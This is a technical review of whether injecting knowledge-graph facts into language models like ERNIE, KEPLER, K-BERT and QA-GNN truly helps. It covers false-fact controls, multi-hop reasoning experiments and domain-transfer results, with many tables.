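| BERT | FEVER | 88.58 | 88.40 | 88.23 |
| ERNIE | Open Entity | 73.85 | 74.13 | 74.26 |
| ERNIE | FIGER | 71.43 | 71.16 | 70.00 |
| ERNIE | TACRED | 66.86 | 66.31 | 66.57 |
| K-Adapter | Open Entity | 76.05 | 76.05 | 76.12 |
| K-Adapter | TACRED | 70.81 | 70.47 | 70.44 |
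| K-Adapter | CosmosQA | 80.04 | 79.52 | 79.99 |

The only statistically significant changes are ERNIE's drops on FewRel, where the graph leaks answers. On every other task, including GLUE, the p-value is above 0.05. Cao and colleagues conclude that injected facts are not the main reason for the improvements earlier papers reported.

### Is a high p-value enough?

A p-value above 0.05 doesn't rule out a difference, and with five runs per condition the test would detect only fairly large ones. ERNIE lost 0.55 points on TACRED after same-type swaps, but the variation between runs gives a 95% confidence interval from a gain of about 0.6 points to a loss of about 1.7. ERNIE's published lead over BERT on TACRED is 2.0 points, so false facts could have removed most of that lead without producing a significant result.

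Results across tasks also suggest a small effect. Excluding FewRel, same-type swaps lowered the score in 11 comparisons, raised it in 4 and left it unchanged in 1. This is weak evidence, because a split at least this uneven would occur about 12% of the time if the facts made no difference. The comparisons are also not independent, since several of them test the same pretrained model.

Some of the gains were also small to begin with. ERNIE with true facts scored 73.85 on Open Entity in this study, barely above the 73.56 that the original ERNIE paper reports for plain BERT. Cao and colleagues don't include a model without injection, so their results can't show how large the gain was in their own setup or what share of it depended on true facts.

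The Natural Questions result is much tighter, with scores that hardly vary between runs and a confidence interval that excludes any effect larger than about 0.3 points in either direction. But for this task and for FEVER, Cao and colleagues gave BERT the document that contains the answer, so it had to find the answer in the text rather than recall it. Relation extraction and entity recognition are similar, since the sentence usually supplies what the model needs. Only LAMA requires recall, and BERT lost more than half of its score there. The experiment supports the claim that these reading tasks don't need true facts in the model, but not the broader claim that true facts are useless. Testing the broader claim would require a task such as answering questions without the document.

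ERNIE and K-Adapter also still had true facts to draw on, because the researchers added the false ones to what BERT and RoBERTa had learned from real text. For ERNIE, they swapped only the entity embeddings, which is consistent with its much smaller drop on LAMA.

### False facts can still form a consistent world

The effect of the swaps depends on whether each entity always got the same replacement. If every "Tim Cook" becomes "Bill Gates" and every "Apple" becomes "Toyota", the triples are false, but the graph has the same shape with different names on its nodes. A model can still learn that companies have CEOs, that people are born in places, and how sentences express these relations. If the replacement instead changed from sentence to sentence, the facts would contradict each other, and there would be little to learn from them.

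Cao and colleagues' examples suggest that they replaced each entity with the same substitute throughout, though they don't say so. They list a "perturbation mapping" in which Cicero becomes Lorde and Rome becomes Disney, and the BERT trained on this text completes "Lorde was born in ___" with "Disney". It could hardly have learned this answer if the substitutes had changed each time. The examples also blur the distinction between swaps that keep an entity's type and swaps that change it. Rome and Disney are presented as sharing a type, while India and Nevada, both places, are presented as differing in type.

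With BERT and K-Adapter, a fixed renaming changes the truth of individual facts but keeps the structure of the graph, so the experiment tests only whether truth matters. The renaming also removes the structure for ERNIE, because its TransE embeddings came from the true graph. After a swap, the difference between two embeddings no longer matches the relation between the two entities in the sentence.

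Recent work with much larger models shows that invented facts can teach useful skills. *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on fictional facts improved performance on real multi-step questions, although the fictional and real facts didn't overlap. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) found the same for agents that learned to search in fictional worlds, except that real training data worked better where memorised knowledge helps. The facts themselves don't transfer. In *FictionalQA* (2025), training on fictional documents made models better at questions about those documents but not at real trivia questions, and some of the stronger models got slightly worse at the trivia. If injection improves relation extraction mainly by giving a model practice with relations, false but consistent triples should work almost as well as true ones.

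### Similar controls on larger models

*KnowLA* (2024) adds entity embeddings to Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, during fine-tuning. Its control replaces the embeddings with random vectors. The fine-tuning uses LoRA, a method that trains a small number of added parameters. The scores are accuracies:

| Version | CommonsenseQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA alone | 56.92 | 68.70 |
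| With random vectors | 57.49 | 69.34 |
| With WordNet embeddings | 58.07 | 69.27 |
| With ConceptNet embeddings | 58.39 | 69.40 |
| With Wikidata embeddings | 57.90 | 68.92 |

On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, random vectors produce nearly the whole gain and beat the embeddings from WordNet and Wikidata. On CommonsenseQA, they produce 0.6 of the 1.5 points that ConceptNet, a graph of common-sense facts, adds. The remaining 0.9 points may be a real effect of the graph, but the paper gives only one score per setting, and doubling the size of LoRA's added matrices raised the CommonsenseQA score by 1.0 point without any graph. In one example, the version with ConceptNet correctly answers "Boojum", a creature from a Lewis Carroll poem. ConceptNet has no entry for it, so the answer clearly didn't come from the graph. The paper also takes it as a sign that the embeddings stimulate the model's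 own reasoning, which is less certain.

A more thorough control comes from Di Francesco, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Collapse Phenomenon in Textual Graph Soft Prompting*. They examined G-Retriever, a system that finds the part of a graph relevant to a question and gives it to a language model in two forms. One is a list of nodes and edges in words. The other is a single vector, the graph token, which a separate network computes from the same nodes and edges. The table shows the share of correct answers with Llama 2 on three sets of questions about graphs, of which WebQSP is about facts from a knowledge graph:

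| Input | ExplaGraphs | SceneGraphs | WebQSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph in words and graph token | 85.56 | 81.35 | 70.33 |
| Graph token from another graph | 84.48 | 80.25 | 69.78 |
| Learned constant instead of the graph token | 85.56 | 81.40 | 71.25 |
| Graph token without the words | 66.43 | 30.20 | 41.34 |

Taking the token from the wrong graph changed scores by at most about one point. Scores on WebQSP can vary that much between two runs of the same model, so Di Francesco and colleagues count only differences above two points. The tokens for different graphs were almost identical, with cosine similarities of 0.985 to 0.998. Yet replacing the token with zeros lowered scores by 60 to 82 points, so the model depended on it as a fixed signal that carries no information about the particular graph. This resembles ERNIE's results with random entities and shows that a component can be necessary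 for a good score without conveying any facts. *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation* (2020) had already found that question-answering models can stay accurate when their graph is heavily corrupted.

Petkar and colleagues (2025), in *A Graph Talks, But Who's Listening?*, used a similar baseline, a language model with a learned prompt and no graph network. On four of six datasets for classifying the nodes of a graph, such as papers or products, this baseline came close to models with a graph network. It failed on the other two, Cora and CiteSeer. With Llama 3, for example, it scored 28.7% on Cora, compared with 86.7% for the better model with a graph network. The text alone was not enough to classify those papers, so the links between them mattered a great deal.

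### Where relevance matters

The G-Retriever table also contains the clearest case in which the facts matter. Removing the text version of the graph lowered scores by 19 to 51 points, because the questions were about the graph and the model had no other good source for the answers. Relevance also matters in *KICGPT* (2024), where a large language model completes Freebase triples with the help of example triples in its prompt, and random examples lowered its scores. *Towards Interpreting Language Models* (2024) added the vectors of single words inside a model while it completed sentences that require two facts. Random words made the correct answer less likely on average, and none did better than words chosen for the sentence.

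For K-BERT, the best evidence that relevance can help comes from Bhana and van Zyl. They ran their own BERT baseline and averaged ten runs per condition, which avoids two weaknesses of the experiment by Fu and colleagues. Their English version of K-BERT sorted news articles into world, business, sports, and science and technology. BERT got 94.60% right. K-BERT got 94.65% when a program chose the added information by its similarity to the sentence, and 95.24% when people chose it by hand. The gain with hand-chosen information is small but statistically significant, and means K-BERT made about 12% fewer errors than BERT.

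However, the people who chose the information picked what would help with the task. Their example is adding "football club" after "Manchester United", which nearly gives the model the answer that the article belongs under sports. Hand-picked information did not improve results on a second task, judging how similar two sentences are, where no such hint was available.

Choosing the right entities may also matter during pretraining. *KEHRL* (2024) compared four options and found that injecting knowledge for every entity gave the lowest scores. Injecting it only for rare entities did slightly better than injecting it only for frequent ones. The paper attributes this to the model already knowing the facts about frequent entities.

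### What a test of KEPLER and CoLAKE would need

The method of Fu and colleagues can't be applied to KEPLER, because KEPLER receives no triples during fine-tuning. A similar test would require repeating its pretraining with false triples, as Cao and colleagues did for ERNIE. The entity descriptions would need the same swaps, because a triple in which Bill Gates runs Apple would otherwise contradict a description of Apple that names Tim Cook. The nearest existing comparison is the WordNet version of KEPLER, which kept more than half of the gain on TACRED with facts that are true but mostly irrelevant to that dataset.

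CoLAKE would be easier to test because it can take triples as input. Giving its anchors random neighbours during fine-tuning would show whether it uses the triples, and giving them wrong entity embeddings would show how much it relies on the embeddings. Pretraining a version on a consistently renamed Wikidata5M would separate the effect of the facts from the effect of practice in predicting relations.

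## Can the models combine injected facts to reach new conclusions?

Training on single triples teaches a model facts but barely helps it combine them. Models do better when they also train on paths of several triples, especially if they write out the intermediate steps. The K-BERT, KEPLER and CoLAKE papers don't test whether models can combine facts. Systems that look up part of a graph for each question answer more common-sense questions correctly, but a program that only counts links in the graph improves accuracy about as much as several of these systems do.

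### Three meanings of reasoning

Papers in this field use the word "reasoning" for at least three tasks:

- Completing a missing triple, which is link prediction. Yasunaga, Bosselut and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Bidirectional Language-Knowledge Graph Pretraining*, give the example of inferring that Y is X's father because Y is the husband of X's mother. But a model can also find the right entity by guessing one of a plausible type, so a good score doesn't show that it combined any facts.
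- Chaining facts, or multi-hop inference. To say where David Beckham's daughter was born, one needs to know who she is and where that person was born. Each fact is one hop.
- Using background facts to answer a question. OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, asks which of four objects would let the most heat through. The answer is a steel spoon, and the question leaves out the fact that steel conducts heat well. A single fact may be enough.

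### Why two stored facts may not yield the conclusion

The question about Beckham's daughter comes from *Triggering Multi-Hop Reasoning for Question Answering in Language Models* (Misra, dos Santos and Shakeri, 2023). Suppose a model has learned both (David Beckham, daughter, Harper Beckham) and (Harper Beckham, place of birth, Los Angeles). Harper Beckham is the bridge entity, the one that links the two facts. The model learned to produce "Los Angeles" from an input that contains her name, but the question doesn't contain it. The model has to identify her internally and then use its remaining layers to look up her birthplace. Training on separate triples doesn't train the model to do this.

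K-BERT and CoLAKE add only triples that directly involve an entity named in the text. If a question asks where David Beckham's daughter was born, they could insert the triple linking him to her, but not the one about her birthplace, which the answer requires. KEPLER's knowledge loss scores one triple at a time.

The layers of K-BERT and CoLAKE could in principle combine several facts already in the input. None of the three papers tests this with multi-hop questions, so they provide no evidence that the models can do it. Yasunaga and colleagues similarly say that earlier work on pretraining with graphs typically adds knowledge about single entities or triples and focuses on classifying entities and relations.

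### Training on paths through a graph

Misra and colleagues directly tested whether injected triples help with two-hop questions. They used the 770-million-parameter and 11-billion-parameter versions of T5, a Google model that generates text. The questions came from a Wikidata-based dataset that lists the two triples behind each answer.

They first trained T5 on the dataset's 95,000 or so triples. The input was a head and a relation, such as "David Beckham; daughter", and the output was the tail. Half of the training examples were ordinary text, to preserve the model's language ability. Both versions learned about 96% of the triples. The table shows the share of exactly correct answers from the larger version:

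| Training | One-hop questions | Two-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on questions | 8.8 | 12.9 |
| Triples, then fine-tuning on questions | 43.6 | 13.5 |
| Triples, then prompts trained on paths and questions | – | 29.4 |

The triples raised the one-hop score by almost 35 points and the two-hop score by 0.6. The largest two-hop gain from triples alone in any of the comparisons was 2.2 points.

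Part of the problem is that the model often failed on single hops. It had memorised 96% of the triples but correctly answered only 43.6% of one-hop questions phrased in ordinary words. If each hop succeeded independently at that rate, the model would answer about 19% of two-hop questions correctly. Its actual score was lower, and hardly above that of the model without the triples. Some of the answers were probably also guesses, since the model without the triples did better on two-hop questions than on one-hop ones.

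Misra and colleagues then added random walks. A random walk starts at an entity, follows a randomly chosen edge to a second entity and continues from there, as in "Violet Tendencies; director; Casper Andreas; place of birth; Sweden". The model received the first entity and the two relations, and had to write the whole path. Training changed only a soft prompt, a series of learned vectors in front of the input, and left the model's own parameters frozen.

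The researchers held out the paths behind the test questions, so the model was trained on the individual facts but not on those combinations. The larger version wrote 58% of the held-out paths correctly, and the smaller one wrote 23%.

The best method used two soft prompts in turn. For example, the first turned a question into the incomplete path "David Beckham; daughter; place of birth", and the second completed the path, ending in "Los Angeles". This raised the larger model's score on two-hop questions from 13.5 to 29.4. It didn't help the smaller model, which scored 8.6 with this method and 11.2 with fine-tuning.

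The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the random walks. The path method writes "Harper Beckham" before it gives the birthplace, so the second lookup can use the name, while the fine-tuned model had to answer at once. Fine-tuning a model to name the bridge entity first, without any random walks, would show how much the walks contribute. The graph was also small, with less than 1% as many triples as Wikidata5M.

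### Chaining without written steps

Recent experiments test whether a model can chain facts without writing out the intermediate step. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each person had a birthday, a university and other attributes, plus one friend and one enemy. A two-hop question might ask for the birthday of someone's friend.

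They divided the people into two groups. Pretraining included two-hop statements about the first group only, while the second group appeared only in biographies with single facts. Fine-tuning then used two-hop questions about three quarters of the first group. The test covered the remaining quarter and the whole second group. The table shows accuracy on two-hop questions:

| Added to pretraining for the first group | First group | Second group |
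|---|---|---|
| Single facts, written as triples | 1% | 1% |
| Two-hop facts in sentences, naming the bridge entity | 2% | 2% |
| Two-hop facts in sentences, without the bridge entity | 54% | 1% |
| Two-hop facts in triple notation, without the bridge entity | 71% | 1% |
| Two-hop facts in both notations, with and without the bridge entity | 76% | 1% |

Writing single facts as triples, the method closest to ordinary knowledge injection, did not help the model combine facts, although the model answered 97% of one-hop questions correctly. Statements that named the bridge entity didn't help by themselves either, perhaps because the test required the model to answer without naming that entity.

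No kind of training carried over to the second group. In some versions this was partly because the model had lost single facts about these people, with one-hop accuracy as low as 37%. But the version with the best two-hop score still answered 82% of one-hop questions about them correctly. Karmim and colleagues suggest that the model learned associations for particular people instead of a general way to combine facts. Some of the right answers for the first group may be recall, since pretraining had included two-hop statements about the same people.

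Accuracy on three-hop questions stayed at 1% to 2% for both groups. Making the model six times larger didn't help the second group, and a model with a Llama-style architecture showed the same pattern. But all of these models were small, and the only links between people were friendship and enmity.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They trained an eight-layer model on artificial facts. The model saw every fact individually, but only some also appeared in two-hop training examples. After long training, it answered new two-hop questions perfectly if both facts had appeared in other two-hop examples. Accuracy also improved if only the second fact had appeared in them, but stayed near chance if the second fact had not.

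The cause seems to be which layers the model uses to look up facts. In a two-hop question, it has identified the bridge entity by about layer 5, so the upper layers must do the second lookup. In a one-hop question, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only convert it into output. The upper layers therefore never learn the fact unless two-hop training requires it. In the Beckham example, the lower layers could get from Harper Beckham to Los Angeles, but the model identifies her only after those layers have run.

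Two further experiments support this account. Training the upper layers on the missing facts, represented as internal vectors, substantially improved the failing cases. So did a looped design, which passes the model's output through the same layers a second time so that it can use the stored facts again.

Looping does not yet make models combine facts reliably. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, found that an existing looped model answered almost no questions whose bridge entity was absent from two-hop training. Their design passes the bridge entity into the second loop in the same form as an input word. Two of its three variants were almost perfect when trained to predict only the answer. When the model was trained to predict every token, as language models normally are, its accuracy rose and then fell, although it still recalled both facts.

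The ability to chain facts also emerges slowly as models get larger. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), most models did little better than guessing on two-hop questions about birth years. An advantage appeared only in the largest runs, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens, and adding 500 tokens of background text mostly removed it. The prompts appear to supply the facts, so the difficulty is probably in combining them rather than recalling them.

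Most injection methods present each triple by itself during training, which may make it harder for the model to combine them. Karmim and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Balesni and colleagues in which models failed to combine facts learned from separate documents. *Position* (2025), a paper on reusing LoRA adapters, predicts the same for adapters on theoretical grounds. If one adapter is trained on who a person's spouse is and another on where that spouse lives, merging them should not let the model answer where the person's spouse lives. By this argument, a model using K-Adapter may also fail to combine facts from different adapters, because they are trained independently.

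### Learning to write longer paths

A model that is allowed to write out its reasoning steps avoids much of this difficulty, because the bridge entity becomes part of its input. Several projects from 2025 and 2026 use knowledge graphs to teach models to reason this way. *KG-TRACES* (2025) describes a model that learns to predict both paths of relations and full paths of triples. If a graph is available, the model uses the predicted relations to retrieve facts from it. Otherwise, it fills in the path from the knowledge stored in its parameters.

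Other methods use reinforcement learning. In *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (2026), a model trained on questions of one to three hops, with rewards derived from the matching paths in the graph. It was also tested on four- and five-hop questions, which were absent from training. Compared with fine-tuning alone, the rewards improved results by 7.5% on four-hop questions and 11.1% on five-hop questions. These gains are better evidence of a general skill than success on question lengths seen in training. Karmim's models, by contrast, failed to get from two hops to three without written steps.

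*KG-Reasoner* (Wang, 2026) also uses reinforcement learning to train a model to explore a graph as part of its written reasoning and to backtrack from wrong paths. The model matched or beat the best earlier methods on eight benchmarks. Both projects use the graph to teach the model a procedure for combining facts, rather than to store triples in its weights.

### Question answering over part of a graph

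Other systems retrieve a small part of a graph, usually ConceptNet, for each question and process it with a graph neural network. The main tests are OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, which has multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

Yasunaga, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *QA-GNN*, score each possible answer separately, in five steps:

1. A program finds the concepts in the question and the answer, such as "crab" and "salt water". It retrieves these concepts and those on short paths between them, such as "sea".
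2. RoBERTa rates the relevance of each concept by estimating how likely its name is to follow the question and answer. The program keeps the 200 best.
3. The model adds a context node, which starts from RoBERTa's vector for the question and answer. It connects this node to the concepts that the text mentions.
4. The nodes exchange information with their neighbours five times.
5. A small network calculates the answer's score from RoBERTa's vector, the final context node and a summary of the graph.

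In step 4, each node t updates its vector h like this:

h′ₜ = f(Σ αₛₜ mₛₜ) + hₜ

The sum runs over the node itself and its neighbours s. The message mₛₜ depends on the neighbour's vector and the relation between the two nodes, αₛₜ is an attention weight, and f is a small network. Information from "crab" can reach "sea" in the first round and "salt water" in the second. The context node also sends and receives messages, so the wording of the question can affect the concepts and vice versa.

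*GreaseLM*, by Zhang, Bosselut and colleagues (2022), mixes text and graph more often. It adds one special token to the text and one special node to the graph, and these two exchange information in every fusion layer. DRAGON, the model from the 2022 paper by Yasunaga and colleagues, uses the same network but pretrains it on text and ConceptNet together. It learns to predict hidden words and hidden edges. All the models below build on RoBERTa's large version, and the scores are accuracies:

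| Model | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, no graph | 68.7 | 64.8 |
| QA-GNN | 73.4 | 67.8 |
| GreaseLM | 74.2 | 66.9 |
| DRAGON | 76.0 | 72.0 |

QA-GNN gains 4.7 points over the text-only model on CommonsenseQA and 3.0 on OpenBookQA. DRAGON gains more than 7 on both. Extra text doesn't explain DRAGON's gain, because a baseline with continued training on text scored only 68.7 and 64.9. Most of the gain doesn't depend on the graph network either, because the model still scored 74.7 and 70.1 when the researchers appended the triples to the text as sentences and used only masked language modelling.

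It is less clear that these gains come from multi-hop inference. The datasets don't record how many facts a question requires, so the GreaseLM and DRAGON papers use substitutes, such as the number of prepositional phrases or the presence of a negation. DRAGON's lead over RoBERTa was largest on questions with no prepositional phrases, supposedly the simplest, where it was 11.5 points, compared with 7.8 on questions with three. QA-GNN gained 4.6 points on questions with a negation, almost the same as its gain on all questions.

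A pilot experiment in the QA-GNN paper comes closer to testing chaining. The models had to answer logical queries on a Freebase graph, such as finding the presidents of European countries that have not held the World Cup. QA-GNN ranked a correct answer in its top three in 40% of cases, compared with 15% for a language model without a graph network.

### Does the graph network need the facts?

In *GNN is a Counter?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) removed parts of QA-GNN and two similar systems to see which ones mattered. They found that the types of nodes and relations were important, but the vectors that represent the concepts were dispensable.

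They then built a much simpler replacement, the Graph Soft Counter. It gives each edge a number between 0 and 1, based only on the relation and on whether each of the two nodes comes from the question, the answer or neither. It sums these numbers across the graph and adds the total to RoBERTa's score for the answer. The counter can detect a location link between a concept in the question and one in the answer, but it can't identify those concepts as a crab and salt water.

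The counter has about 3,000 trainable parameters, compared with 2.8 million in QA-GNN's graph module, but it scored higher than both QA-GNN and GreaseLM, with 74.5 on CommonsenseQA and 70.3 on OpenBookQA. It did best when the graph contained only concepts from the question and answer, so bridging concepts such as "sea" did not help. Even a simple count of each type of direct link, fed to a small network, reached 73.6 on CommonsenseQA.

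QA-GNN might still chain facts, but its scores on these benchmarks are no evidence that it does. DRAGON beats the counter by 1.5 and 1.7 points, but it is unclear whether better reasoning or the additional pretraining explains that lead, since nobody has given the counter the same pretraining.

A different control leaves the model alone and damages the graph. For *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, the researchers trained models on the real ConceptNet, froze them and then altered every edge. The table gives the accuracy of MHGRN, a graph network designed to follow multi-hop paths, combined with BERT:

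| Graph at test time | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|
| None (text-only model) | 53.4 | 62.0 |
| Original | 57.2 | 68.0 |
| Relations swapped between edges | 53.4 | 67.3 |
| Edges moved to other entities | 52.2 | 67.0 |
| All but ten edges deleted | 51.0 | 67.6 |
| Relations replaced by a trained program | 55.5 | 67.7 |

On OpenBookQA, the model kept almost all of its gain with hardly any graph left, so it can't have been reasoning over the facts at test time. On CommonsenseQA, the simple changes eliminated the gain, and only the trained program, which the researchers had rewarded for keeping accuracy high, preserved about half of it. The graph's content therefore mattered on CommonsenseQA. The model could still have been counting links, because swapping the relations also changes the counts of each type of link.

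People also rated how relevant the paths that MHGRN weighted most heavily were to the question and answer, for questions it had answered correctly. Even with the original graph, the average rating was about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. These paths therefore can't explain how the model reached its answers.

Newer models may make more use of a graph's structure. *The Compressive Knowledge Graph Hypothesis* (2026) compares real graphs with shuffled ones that keep much of the wording but scramble the relations. Google's Gemini made the strongest and most stable use of the structure. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters gained less, and the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model was weaker and more easily misled by a corrupted graph. The task was to generate scientific hypotheses, which have no single correct chain of facts to check.

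## Do the gains carry over to new domains and harder tests?

KEPLER keeps a small advantage when a few-shot test moves from Wikipedia to medical text, while ERNIE and KnowBert often score below the models they start from. K-BERT's results on English text depend on the task. Scores drop sharply on few-shot tests in which most sentences state none of the candidate relations, but the researchers who built these tests did not run them on KEPLER, CoLAKE or K-BERT. Nearly all the results date from 2019 to 2024.

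### From Wikipedia to medical text

FewRel takes its training and test sentences from Wikipedia. *FewRel 2.0* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2019) added a test set from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. They matched PubMed sentences with a medical knowledge graph called UMLS and had at least two people check each match, which left 25 relations with 100 sentences each. One relation, "may treat", links a drug to a disease, such as ribavirin to hepatitis C. Models still train on Wikipedia sentences, then must recognise the medical relations from one or five examples of each.

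With the prototype method, plain BERT's accuracy in the 5-way 1-shot test falls from 80.7% on Wikipedia text to 40.1% on medical text. Guessing would give 20%. When Gao and colleagues moved ten of the medical relations, with 1,000 sentences, into the training set, the accuracy of their best method rose from 56.3% to 72.3%. The second score covers only the other 15 relations, so the comparison is approximate.

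Wang and colleagues ran KEPLER and its rivals on the medical test with the prototype method and with the sentence-pair method, which puts the new sentence and an example into one input. The table shows accuracy with five relations to choose from:

| Model | Prototype, 1 example | Prototype, 5 examples | Sentence pair, 1 example | Sentence pair, 5 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 40.1 | 51.5 | 67.4 | 78.6 |
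| ERNIE, on BERT | 49.4 | 65.6 | 56.2 | 69.0 |
| KnowBert, on BERT | 64.4 | 79.9 | 66.1 | 77.9 |
| RoBERTa | 64.7 | 82.8 | 66.8 | 81.8 |
| ERNIE, on RoBERTa | 54.4 | 80.5 | 59.3 | 72.9 |
| KnowBert, on RoBERTa | 55.7 | 71.8 | 50.7 | 66.0 |
| Continued-training baseline | 62.0 | 83.1 | 63.2 | 77.7 |
| KEPLER | 66.4 | 84.0 | 67.2 | 82.1 |

With one example and the prototype method, KEPLER leads its baseline by 4.4 points, slightly more than its 3.9-point lead on Wikipedia text, so by that comparison the gain carries over in full. But extra training on text had lowered the baseline's score below the released RoBERTa's, by 2.7 points with the prototype method and 3.6 with the sentence-pair method. KEPLER leads the released RoBERTa by only 1.8 points with the first method and less than half a point with the second. In the one-example tests, most of KEPLER's lead over its baseline comes from avoiding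 that drop, much as on LAMA.

Plain BERT scores about the same as KEPLER with the sentence-pair method, 67.4 against 67.2. Wang and colleagues suggest that BERT benefits here from a second pretraining task that RoBERTa lacks, judging whether one passage follows another. However, BERT's score is uncertain. Gao and colleagues report 56.3 for BERT with the same method on the same test, although the two papers give identical scores for it on Wikipedia text. The KEPLER paper doesn't explain the 11-point difference.

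### Why do ERNIE and KnowBert often lose ground?

Wang and colleagues argue that a new domain may need very different entity linkers and entity embeddings, and that ERNIE has no information about biomedical entities. They believe KEPLER has learned a general ability to extract facts from context.

The RoBERTa version of ERNIE fits this explanation. With one example and the prototype method, it scores 2.0 points above RoBERTa on Wikipedia text but 10.2 below it on medical text. KnowBert's RoBERTa version scores below RoBERTa on both, by 3.4 points on Wikipedia text and 9.0 on medical text, so the change of domain doesn't fully explain its losses. Rebuilding KnowBert on RoBERTa may have contributed, since it was designed for BERT.

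The results for the BERT-based models don't fit the explanation that bad links to medical entities are the main problem, because such links should do harm whichever classifier follows. On medical text with the prototype method, ERNIE beats plain BERT by 9.3 points and KnowBert beats it by 24.3, far more than KnowBert's 6.0-point gain on Wikipedia text. With the sentence-pair method, ERNIE scores 11.2 points below BERT and KnowBert scores 1.4 below it.

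A more likely explanation for the BERT results is that plain BERT's vectors suit the prototype method poorly and many kinds of further training improve them. RoBERTa, which uses no graph, scores about as high as the BERT version of KnowBert. *Matching the Blanks* trains BERT to give similar vectors to sentences that mention the same two entities, without using triples or entity embeddings. With the prototype method, the KEPLER paper's version of it raises BERT's score by 12.0 points with one example and 25.2 with five, but with the sentence-pair method and one example it lowers the score by 21.2 points. The effect of extra training evidently depends a lot on how well it suits the classifier.

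Wang and colleagues don't report running ERNIE on the medical sentences without its entity input, a test that would show directly whether wrong links do harm. The main evidence for their claim about KEPLER's general ability is its small gain on TACRED with the names hidden. Medicine is also not entirely new to KEPLER, since Wikipedia has many articles about drugs and diseases.

The biomedical model KeBioLM did about as well with random entities as with the correct ones, so even a model built for medicine may not depend on the right facts.

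### Rare and frequent entities

KEPLER's gain on TACRED was only slightly larger for the rarest entities than for the others. In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues gradually hid the entity names, starting with the rarest. KEPLER's lead was generally much larger while most names were still visible than after most were hidden. They conclude that the gain comes mainly from handling names better, but that rare names aren't the main source of it.

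*KEHRL* reports larger differences. Its comparison starts from BERT's base version and varies which entities receive facts from the graph:

| Facts injected for | Entity recognition (F1) | Relation extraction (F1) | Sentiment (accuracy) | Document search (MRR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No entities | 83.4 | 91.7 | 93.5 | 39.8 |
| All entities | 82.5 | 89.6 | 92.5 | 38.3 |
| Frequent entities only | 84.8 | 93.9 | 94.0 | 40.4 |
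| Rare entities only | 86.1 | 95.2 | 95.8 | 41.1 |

On all four tasks, adding facts about rare entities improves scores by 0.7 to 1.8 points more than adding facts about frequent ones. Either set helps on its own, but adding both together hurts performance. The paper suggests that not all entities are useful for understanding a sentence, which doesn't explain why each set helps when added alone. The total amount of injected text might matter more than which entities it describes.

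The choice of tasks also raises doubts. The relation extraction test, SemEval-2010 Task 8, covers relations between nouns, mostly ordinary words, so facts about obscure people or places should rarely matter. Rare entities raise the sentiment score by 2.3 points, although Liu and colleagues found that a graph has almost no effect on sentiment tasks. The comparison gives one score per setting and has no condition with random facts, so it can't show that the content of the facts produced these gains.

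### K-BERT on English text

Bhana and van Zyl tested their English version of K-BERT on news classification and on STS-B, a set of sentence pairs that people have rated for similarity. They cut Wikidata down to entries about business, sports, people, cities and countries, and kept only each entry's names, description and type, so the graph had no triples like (Tim Cook, CEO of, Apple). They used a small language model to choose which entry to add by comparing it with the sentence, and added nothing if the match was too weak.

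On STS-B, the added information lowered BERT's correlation with human ratings from 85.73 to 85.66 (100 is perfect). When the researchers left out one or two kinds of information at a time, the best version reached 85.80, slightly above plain BERT. They conclude that every kind of information introduces noise. However, scores varied by about 0.5 between runs, so both the drop and the recovery could be due to chance.

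Only the hand-picked information brought a clear gain. The automatic method did slightly better than BERT on news, but again not significantly. Adding information only where it fit within the 128-token limit raised accuracy from 94.65% to just 94.69%, so text cut to make room was not the main problem.

Cadeddu, Chessa and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Scholarly Understanding*, had more success with automatic injection. They adapted K-BERT to sort the abstracts of computer science papers into artificial intelligence, software engineering and human-computer interaction. Their graph has 9,258 triples about research topics, such as which topic is part of which larger one. They also tried the plain-text method that the original K-BERT paper lacked, adding triples after the abstract as ordinary sentences. The table shows F1, averaged over ten runs:

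| Training papers | BERT | Triples as sentences | K-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 85.5 | 85.8 | 86.9 |
| 6,000 | 86.0 | 86.3 | 87.1 |
| 9,000 | 86.8 | 86.8 | 87.0 |

With 3,000 training papers, K-BERT does as well as BERT with 9,000. Scores varied by less than one point between runs, so its 1.4-point lead over ten runs is unlikely to be due to chance, although the paper includes no significance test. The lead almost disappears with 9,000 papers. KEPLER's advantage on FewRel also shrinks with more examples, so injecting triples may be most useful where labelled data are scarce.

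K-BERT also beats the plain-text method, by 1.1 points with the smallest training set. This is some evidence that its sentence tree helps, but the lead could also come from better triples, because the two methods choose them differently. K-BERT looks for topic names in the text, while the other method takes two triples for each topic that an existing database assigns to the paper.

The graph also matches the task unusually closely. A triple that places a topic within artificial intelligence almost gives the right category, much like "football club" in the news experiment. A test with random triples would show how much of the gain depends on such hints, but Cadeddu and colleagues didn't run one.

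### When most sentences state none of the relations

By 2021 the best model on FewRel had reached 93.9% in the 5-way 1-shot test, above the human score of 92.2%. Sabo, Elazar and colleagues argue in *Revisiting Few-shot Relation Classification* (2021) that this result is a poor guide to practical use. FewRel has the same number of sentences for every relation, its entities are mostly proper names, and every test sentence expresses one of the candidate relations. In practice, someone searching news articles for company founders, for example, would find that almost every sentence is about something else.

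The second part of FewRel 2.0 uses Wikipedia sentences, and up to half of its answers are "none of these". Sabo and colleagues consider even this unrealistic, and built a few-shot test from TACRED. It keeps ten relations for testing, gives the model examples of five at a time, and draws the sentence to classify at random from all the remaining sentences. The right answer is "none of these" in 97.5% of cases.

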